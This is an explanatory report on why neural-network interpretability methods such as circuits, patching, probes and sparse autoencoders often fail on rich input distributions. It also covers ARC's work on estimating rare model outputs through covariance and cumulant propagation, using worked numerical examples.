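# Why interpretability methods that work on simple inputs fail on richer ones

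## Explanations of neural networks and the inputs they are tested on

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and why it gives the outputs it does. It is needed because developers choose how a network learns, but the training process determines what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have many methods for finding out what a network has learned. Many of these methods gave clear answers on small images, template sentences or tiny networks that had learned a single puzzle, but on ordinary photographs and prose they have often given partial answers and sometimes wrong ones.

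One possible cause of these failures is the data. An *input distribution* is the set of inputs on which someone trains a model or tests an explanation, and how often each kind occurs. A distribution is *rich* if it contains many kinds of input, properties that depend on one another, parts that combine, or rare cases that matter. Web text is rich in this sense, unlike a list of two-digit sums.

### Networks, activations and transformers

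A neural network turns an input, represented as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are the network's *activations*. A neuron is a single position in a layer, and its activation is one number. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with the input. Researchers who observe activations therefore learn only how the network processes the inputs they tested.

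The transformer is the design behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer has two parts, a set of *attention heads* and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds in a mix of their information in those proportions. The MLP then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the running list, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier components added. This makes transformers convenient to study, because a researcher can remove or swap one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum alone. At the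 end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

### Four kinds of explanation

In this report, an explanation is a simpler account of a network that predicts what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of work. One studies why a model made a particular decision. The other, which became known as mechanistic interpretability, studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. An explanation of the second kind covers inputs that nobody has looked at, so the choice of test data matters.

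An *attribution map*, also called a saliency map, scores each part of one input by how much it influenced the output. For a photograph that a classifier labels "dog", the highest scores might fall on the pixels of the snout. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Attribution maps show which pixels matter but not how the network uses them.

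A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether the current word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but researchers have to intervene on the network to determine whether it uses the information.

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. The standard example is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after the tokens A B C A B. In a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, two attention heads do this together. A head in the first layer writes into each position which token came just before it. At the second B, an "induction head" in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed the first B, which is C, and copies it.

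A *sparse dictionary* rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations over a large body of text. It approximates a list of activations h as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries and z holds the strength of each entry, with nearly all strengths zero. The training objective penalises the reconstruction error and, in the standard version, the sum of the strengths. Researchers call each entry a *latent* and label it by looking at the inputs on which it is active. For example, they might label one latent "mathematical notation".

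Dictionaries became popular because single neurons proved hard to label. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and for images of cars. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, and researchers have produced superposition in toy models. Barez and colleagues still consider it unproven for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

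All four kinds of explanation depend on the researcher's choice of inputs. An attribution map concerns one input. A probe learns whatever regularities its labelled training set contains. A circuit is found using a set of prompts that stands in for a task, and an SAE's dictionary entries depend on the text used to train it. A reader usually cannot tell from the finished explanation how wide a range of inputs was used.

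### Patching

Most evidence for circuits comes from *patching*, replacing an activation with one from another input to test its effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. To find where a language model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap for every layer shows which layers carry this information.

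The direction of the swap matters too. Copying activations from a prompt that works into one that doesn't tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when either of two heads is enough on its own, so removing one has little effect.

The components a patching experiment identifies depend on the pair of prompts. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence identifies components that track the language of the prompt, while comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" identifies those that select which fact to recall. The experiment misses any component that treats both prompts alike, however much it contributes to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching results always depend on a distribution of prompts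 and do not describe behaviour outside it.

### The faithfulness score

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they need to know how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. They keep the circuit running and *ablate* everything else, which means overwriting the other activations with something uninformative: zeros, an average over a dataset, or values from a prompt with a different answer. *Faithfulness* is how closely the result reproduces the full model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

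f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the measured behaviour, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated.

The task that researchers have used most for this is indirect object identification. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right continuation is "Mary", and m is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In an invented example, m averages 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit over 200 such prompts with various names. Then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. The score can also fall below 0, or exceed 1 if m is higher for the circuit than for the full model.

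That 0.8 is an average, so it could conceal large differences between prompts. Suppose the 200 prompts fall into two equal halves. The full model has the same average on both halves, and so does the ablated model, but the circuit averages 3.5 on one half and 1.5 on the other. It then scores 1.2 on the first half, where it overshoots the full model, and 0.4 on the second, where it misses most of the behaviour, but its overall score is still 0.8.

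Something like this happens with a real circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the original evaluation, which used a slightly simpler ratio with no baseline subtracted, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got systematically higher scores on prompts that begin "John and Mary" than on prompts that begin "Mary and John", with John the giver in both. The middle half of the scores for single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gives substantially higher figures than averaging first and then taking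 the percentage.

The dataset also affects the score through ablation. When researchers replace a component's output with its average over a dataset, they remove only the information that varies across that dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, the information that a name should come next survives the ablation, and the circuit gets credit for a behaviour that it only partly produces. Miller and colleagues accept this as a legitimate choice, so long as researchers say which task they mean. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless without its dataset, and 0.8 on the fifteen sentence templates behind the indirect-object prompts is a much weaker claim than 0.8 on natural text would be.

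### Three ways to fail on richer data

People who say that an interpretability method "doesn't work on realistic data" may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence and a different fix.

An explanation that fits the narrow data it was found on may be false of the same model on wider data. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give a clear example in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their prompts list objects in boxes and then ask what one of the boxes contains. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though a person would call both the same task. Failures like this are to be expected when several explanations fit the available data equally well, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, those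 explanations can diverge arbitrarily on data that nobody has checked.

A circuit may still transfer to new data even when a search on that data finds a different circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but the connections specific to one frequency band mostly worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test of transfer is therefore the old circuit's score on the new inputs, which Rai and colleagues measured.

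A second possibility is that the method gives a wrong or incomplete answer even when researchers rerun it on rich data. Many circuit-finding methods score each connection on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the connections that rank highest. If a connection has an effect of 2.0 on one prompt in fifty and no effect on the rest, its average is 0.04, and it ranks below a connection with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. The method may then drop it from the circuit, although the model depends on it in those rare cases. A method can also include too much, for example by returning one circuit that merges two mechanisms. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem, because both come from how the method summarises the data.

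Finally, a method may work on a network trained on simple data and fail on a different network trained on rich data. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). Researchers reverse-engineered it and found that it used a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as combinations of waves. This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but it doesn't show whether the same tools would explain addition in a model that learned arithmetic from web text along with many other things. That model may have learned several ways to add, and it may use the same components for other tasks.

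### Rich inputs, large models and the word "multimodal"

Models trained on richer data are usually larger as well, which makes them harder to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists three difficulties for models above 70 billion parameters: components can combine across layers in many more ways, superposition may become more severe, and each output depends on so many heads that it is hard to determine how much each contributed. At least the first and third would arise regardless of the training data. Published comparisons seldom separate the effects of model size and training data. Mueller and colleagues, for example, warn that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from "larger models that have been exposed to more data", which differ from it in both respects.

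If the methods fail because models are large, researchers mostly need more computing power and more automation. If they fail because the data is rich, a small model trained on rich data should already show the problem, and anyone can study it there with little computing power.

For the first two kinds of failure, the effects of model size and input richness are fairly easy to separate, because the model stays fixed while the inputs change. Size cannot account for a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 within one network, although a larger network may well have more room for the separate mechanisms that cause such drops. Failures on models trained on richer data are harder to attribute. A clean test would be to train one architecture on both simple and rich data, or to train models of different sizes on the same data. Makou and colleagues used five models that allow the second comparison, since they range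 from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on the same text.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models, and found that interpretability did not improve with the size of the model or the dataset. This is useful evidence about scale but weaker evidence about the richness of inputs, because a dataset can grow tenfold by adding more pictures of the same sort.

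The word "multimodal", common in discussions of rich data, has two unrelated meanings. In statistics, a distribution is multimodal if it has several peaks, or more loosely if its items fall into several distinct clusters. In machine learning, a multimodal model takes several kinds of input, such as images and text. A file of English sentences and Python programs is multimodal only in the statistical sense, because all of it is text. A set of near-identical photographs of one street corner, each with a near-identical caption, has two modalities but perhaps only one cluster. *Mixture* is a good substitute for the statistical sense, so "multimodal" can be reserved for models.

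## Predicting a network's outputs from simple assumptions about its inputs

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, predict a neural network's average output without running it. They describe the inputs with a probability distribution and calculate from the weights how each layer transforms that distribution. This makes their assumptions about the data explicit, which most explanations of neural networks do not do. If the prediction is wrong, one can work out which assumption failed and how much error it caused.

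The Alignment Research Center's main use for such predictions is *low-probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to observe by testing. A billion test runs will probably miss a disastrous output that occurs on one input in a trillion, but that output may become much more common when the inputs change. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

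The same post states a general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For any network, there should be a "mechanistic" estimator that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, predicts its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people don't have to understand it, because an algorithm reads it. "Mechanistic" is defined only informally, to mean that the estimator must deduce its answer from the structure and must not assume that untried inputs behave like those already tried. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network is then run on a hundred of its 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 each time. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, since it has found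 no reason for the other inputs to produce 1 as well.

### Covariance propagation

ARC's simplest serious method models the activations at every layer as Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A Gaussian is convenient because specifying it takes only the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

If the inputs to a linear layer are Gaussian, its outputs are exactly Gaussian too. If the inputs have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W, the outputs have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

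The next step is the nonlinear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a Gaussian z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

E[max(z, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is about 0.40, and a similar calculation gives a variance of about 0.34. For two neurons, the covariance after the ReLU is a sum of terms containing the first, second, third and higher powers of their covariance before it. When that covariance is small, the later terms hardly matter.

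After the ReLU the activation is no longer Gaussian, since half of its values are exactly zero. The method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance before moving to the next layer. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that this is the best-fitting Gaussian by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. But in the example, the fitted Gaussian puts about a quarter of its probability below zero, and a ReLU never outputs negative values. If a neuron in the next layer flips the sign of this activation and applies another ReLU, its true output is always 0, but the method predicts an average of about 0.09.

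In a wide network with random weights, such errors mostly disappear, because each neuron sums many weakly related activations. This sum is close to Gaussian even if the individual activations are not.

### Higher cumulants and random networks

Researchers can correct the remaining error by tracking more than means and covariances, which are the first- and second-order *cumulants* of a distribution. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. They also capture dependence that covariances miss. Let a and b be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let c = ab. Each pair has zero covariance, but any two of the variables determine the third, and the third-order cumulant of a, b and c is 1. Higher orders take more computation to track, because a layer of n neurons has n² cumulants of order two and n³ of order three.

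Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduced the idea of passing cumulants from step to step through a calculation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm that takes less time than sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights and independent Gaussian inputs. To estimate the expected output with an average squared error of order ε², sampling takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² arithmetic operations in a network of width n, for a total of order n²/ε². Their algorithm takes time of order n/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and requires a fairly strict error target, with ε² at most of order 1/n².

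The algorithm needs two details for its error to keep shrinking as the network gets wider. It gives separate treatment to cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these stay large as width increases. When the highest cumulant order it tracks is odd, it also keeps one summary number from the next order up.

Wu and colleagues then tested ReLU networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to order four. They compared the estimates with averages over 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples. Their best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers they beat it by a factor of around 1,000, but with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to Alignment Research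 Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

The new algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that.

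### Why trained networks are harder

The result depends on the weights being random. In a random network the low-order cumulants contain most of the departure from a Gaussian, but training can make particular high-order ones important. ARC researchers didn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with a single wide hidden layer and trained output weights, since the largest cumulants might not be the low-order ones.

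As an extreme example, suppose a network has learned to compute whether an even number of its ten Gaussian inputs are negative. Knowing any nine of the inputs doesn't help predict the answer, so the lowest-order cumulant that links the output to the inputs has order eleven. A layer of width 256 has 256^11 cumulants of that order, or about 3 × 10^26, which is too many to compute.

ARC's proposed remedy is to give the estimator "advice" that identifies which high-order cumulants matter, and to update this advice at every training step. Nobody has yet made this work for trained networks in general. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate random ones by minimising their own estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantee on the estimates no longer holds once the weights aren't random. ARC's public contest for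 better estimators begins with random networks, though AIcrowd, which hosts it, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal.

Working layer by layer also discards information about how a value arose. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. A layer-by-layer model that cannot capture the function treats the two answers as independent and equally likely to be yes or no, so it predicts an average output of 0.5.

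All of these failures can occur with very simple inputs. The restriction on input distributions is a separate problem. The algorithm needs a formula for the input distribution, and Wu and colleagues list handling cases where researchers have only example inputs as an open problem. Even a network with random weights would run into this problem on photographs, while a trained network would avoid it on Gaussian noise because the formula for that distribution is known.

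### Inputs that fall into clusters

A one-dimensional example shows how badly a Gaussian can describe a mixture. Suppose half of the inputs cluster around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each cluster. The Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. It puts about 38% of inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but only about 3 in 10 million fall there, because an input in that range is at least five standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. If a neuron is active only in this range, the Gaussian overestimates how often it is active by a factor of more than a million. The Gaussian also underestimates how many inputs lie near the clusters. For example, it puts about 10% of inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, while the true figure is about 48%.

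The third-order cumulant is zero because the two clusters are symmetrical, so the problem first shows up in the fourth-order cumulant, which is −2.

When each input falls into one of two clusters, the error from assuming a Gaussian distribution depends on how the network combines the inputs. If a neuron adds up hundreds of inputs that fall into their clusters independently, the sum is close to Gaussian. If all of the inputs switch clusters together, as many pixels do between a photograph of a beach and one of a forest, the sum usually has two clusters as well, and the error passes into the network. Inputs often switch together in natural data.

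The obvious fix is to use one Gaussian for each cluster and average the predictions. Wu and colleagues cite work by Fischer and colleagues that did something similar for small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using separate cumulants for each class. This works if we know the clusters and there are few of them. Inputs that combine ten independent two-way choices form 1,024 clusters, and web text has no agreed list of clusters.

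### Features with a common cause

Assuming independence can make an estimate wrong by a much larger factor. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in twenty particular directions at once. Suppose a researcher finds a feature responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all twenty are active together is (1/100)^20 = 10^-40, which is effectively zero.

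Now suppose instead that a single circumstance, present in 1 input in 100, activates all twenty features, and that they are otherwise inactive. A researcher who measured the features one at a time would get the same frequencies as before. But the chance that all twenty are active together is now 1/100, so an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 10^38.

That case would be easy to catch, because the features would be perfectly correlated. A weaker common cause is harder to notice. If the features are independent except on one input in a million, where something activates all of them, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in a million, but the correlation between any two features is only about 0.0001. With a million test inputs, random variation in a measured correlation is around 0.001, ten times as large, so the features would look independent in the data. The estimate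 of 10^-40 would still be too low by a factor of 10^34.

ARC uses the calculation as an illustration and does not claim that real features are independent. It has also sketched a variant of the sparse autoencoder that models activations as sums of independent features. Features of natural text often have common causes, such as a document's topic or language, so an explanation that multiplies probabilities needs evidence about the rare cases where features occur together, as well as how often each feature occurs.

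### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested low-probability estimation on three trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a given token would get the highest logit. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, sequences of Python tokens that always end in a colon, and English words. In all eight, the token at each position is chosen independently of the others. The "English" inputs therefore have realistic word frequencies but no grammar, and one contains "invent School not found from".

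For each model and input distribution, the researchers ran the model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to estimate the true probability of each output token. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 2^16 model runs, about 65,000, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

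Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. One version adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately. The other swapped tokens one at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together.

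The main competing method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, split each activation just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations gave 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the fraction of these that produced the target token. A simpler method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

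Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the Gaussian. The Gaussian was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But importance sampling needs to find inputs that trigger the output, which Wu and Hilton point out can be impossible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search would find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

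*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines why the methods fail on the same models and distributions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens, because its two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other and language-model activations have extreme values more often than a Gaussian allows. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

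Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that fits a distribution with more extreme values, then multiplies the chances of passing each of a series of thresholds leading to the target. It beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model under a score that penalises over- and underestimates about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better under a score that heavily penalises underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. The new method still treats the coordinates of the fitted distribution as independent, and its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails.

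The input tokens were independent, so dependence between them cannot explain any of these errors. The trained models still produced activations with dependent parts and heavy tails. The experiments are therefore evidence about the difficulty with trained networks, but they did not test natural text. Hilton acknowledged this limitation in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, saying of distributions with independent tokens that "there's not a ton of richness you can have".

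### A failed conjecture and the problem of real inputs

ARC had hoped to strengthen the matching sampling principle by proving that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Since "mechanistic" has no formal definition, this would have let researchers, or AI systems, search for good estimators by looking for ones that beat sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. Estimators with this advantage exist for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but not for every problem. The counterexample does not disprove the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only weak evidence against it. It is built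 artificially from random functions, so it has no direct bearing on whether the methods can handle natural data.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists what ARC's programme still needs, including estimators for many kinds of computation and tools that detect structure as training adds it to a network. It separately lists a way to handle real-world distributions, which are often available only as a large collection of examples, such as the prompts that people send to ChatGPT.

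A collection of example prompts is a poor substitute for a formula that describes the input distribution. If researchers treat the collection as the whole distribution, they can calculate exactly how often the model fails on it, but this is ordinary testing, and it assigns zero probability to any failure outside the collection. If they fit a Gaussian to the prompts, they risk the errors that clusters and common causes produce. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of a separate generative model. This generator would turn random numbers into text for the model under study, so the two models would form one larger network with simple inputs. That network would be harder to analyze because the generator is itself a trained model, and the estimate would apply to real prompts only as far as the generator reproduces them, including the rare ones.

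## Explanations tested on too narrow a dataset

Researchers test an explanation of a network on a set of example inputs, which may exercise only a small part of what the network can do. *Coverage* is the share of a network's range of activations that a test dataset reaches. If coverage is low, several explanations can fit every input in the dataset but disagree about inputs outside it.

For example, suppose two activations, a and b, can each take any value between 0 and 1, so that every input is a point in a square. A neuron in the next layer is active when a is above 0.5 and b is below 0.5. In the test dataset, b never rises above 0.1. A researcher who studies this dataset proposes a simpler rule, that the neuron is active when a is above 0.5. The rule is correct on every test input but wrong whenever both activations are above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of the square.

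Dividing the square into 100 equal cells gives a crude measure of coverage. The test inputs reach at most the 10 cells in the bottom row, or 10% of the range. More inputs like them would not reveal the mistake, but an input with both activations at 0.8 would. Researchers cannot count cells this way for a real layer, because just twenty activations with ten steps each give 10^20 cells, and many of those may correspond to no possible input. Instead, they check coverage indirectly by testing an explanation on inputs that differ in a known way from the ones they used to find it.

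### Neurons in BERT

An early example comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers commonly labeled a neuron by finding the sentences in a large body of text that activated it most and describing what they had in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the top ten sentences from each of four bodies of text. The sentences from one source often shared a clear theme, but the theme tended to change with the source. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons.

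One cause is that each body of text contains only a small fraction of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two terms, a and b, and only a varies much in encyclopedia articles while only b varies much in novels. The sentences that activate it most will have a high a in the encyclopedia and a high b in the novels. A researcher who uses only one source will find a label that fits that source but describes only half of what the neuron responds to.

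The geometry of BERT's activations also contributes to the illusion, because sentences with similar meanings have similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close neighbours and share a topic, so even a random direction can seem to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought human error might contribute too, since people looking for a pattern in ten sentences sometimes find one that isn't there.

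Repeating the exercise on a second body of text is an easy check, because a spurious pattern is unlikely to appear in both. The check is still incomplete, because the top ten sentences show only a neuron's strongest activations, and much of the neuron's effect on the model may come from weaker ones that nobody has examined.

### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's activations, for example by plotting them in two or three dimensions, and then interpret the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new inputs.

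Their main task was bracket matching, in which a model predicts the next bracket in a string with twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 such strings. The first layer appeared to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second appeared to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

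Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention head. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the current position and another called a *key* for each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. *Low-rank projection* keeps only the few directions along which they vary most. *Clustering* sorts them into groups and replaces each one with the centre of the nearest group. In both cases, the researchers put the simplified keys and queries back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's.

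The simplified model needed only four dimensions to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original chose the right bracket only about 75% of the time, and a simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

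The projection fails for much the same reason as the simple rule in the two-activation example. The directions that vary most in training strings carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is usually enough for familiar strings. Handling new strings requires finer differences in depth. The directions that carry these differences vary less, so the projection discards them, just as the researcher in the example ignored b.

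A broader sample would help if the original one contained no deep strings. It would help less with a feature that the network represents weakly, because the projection keeps what varies most, even when something else matters more. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists similar proposed fixes for sparse dictionaries: retraining on the new data, training on text the model generates, giving rare examples more weight, and adding capacity to the dictionary. Its own method adjusts only the part of the dictionary that reconstructs the activations.

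Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues put all of the head's attention on the best match instead of spreading it, a change that requires no data. The simplified model was faithful to the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The researchers then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, and tested the simplified attention heads on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement with the original was consistently lower on the new languages. Unlike with the artificial strings, though, there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the next closing bracket.

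The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

Friedman and colleagues compare their results with the history of research on the retina. Early experiments used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Researchers who later used natural scenes found, among other things, neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. They could not have discovered what those neurons do by showing a single bar or grid.

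### Induction heads on natural text

In the standard account, an induction head relies on a first-layer head that marks each token with the one before it. If the text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", the induction head looks for the token marked with "Durs", finds "ley", and predicts it again.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a strict test for explanations like this. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a given behaviour, or matter only in certain respects. The test replaces all of those activations at once with ones from other inputs and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the explanation is correct and complete, the replacements should not weaken the behaviour.

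In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied the test to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They used OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and looked only at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help. They measured the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text as input. The explanation had to account for this difference of 0.053.

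According to the standard account, an induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its keys only on what the earlier head wrote about the previous token, and the information it copies only on the token at the attended position. Testing these three claims one at a time restored 51%, 79% and 90% of the lost performance. Testing them together restored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Most of the induction heads' contribution on real text therefore came from something the account leaves out.

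The researchers improved the account in steps:

- Letting the induction heads use the typical effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens raised the figure to 62%.
- Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. An induction head may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match.
- Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched gave 91%, but it also left their behaviour unexplained.
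- A more specific version treated the copy-finding heads as if they attended only to the current token, and recovered 86%.
- Adding exceptions for the previous-token head, which behaves differently around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to", brought the final figure to 89%.

The refined account is much better, but longer and less tidy. The researchers call the last set of exceptions "clearly somewhat wrong" because it treats several kinds of unusual behaviour as one. The 89% recovery applies only to the selected tokens. Recovery was lower when they evaluated the same hypotheses on all tokens.

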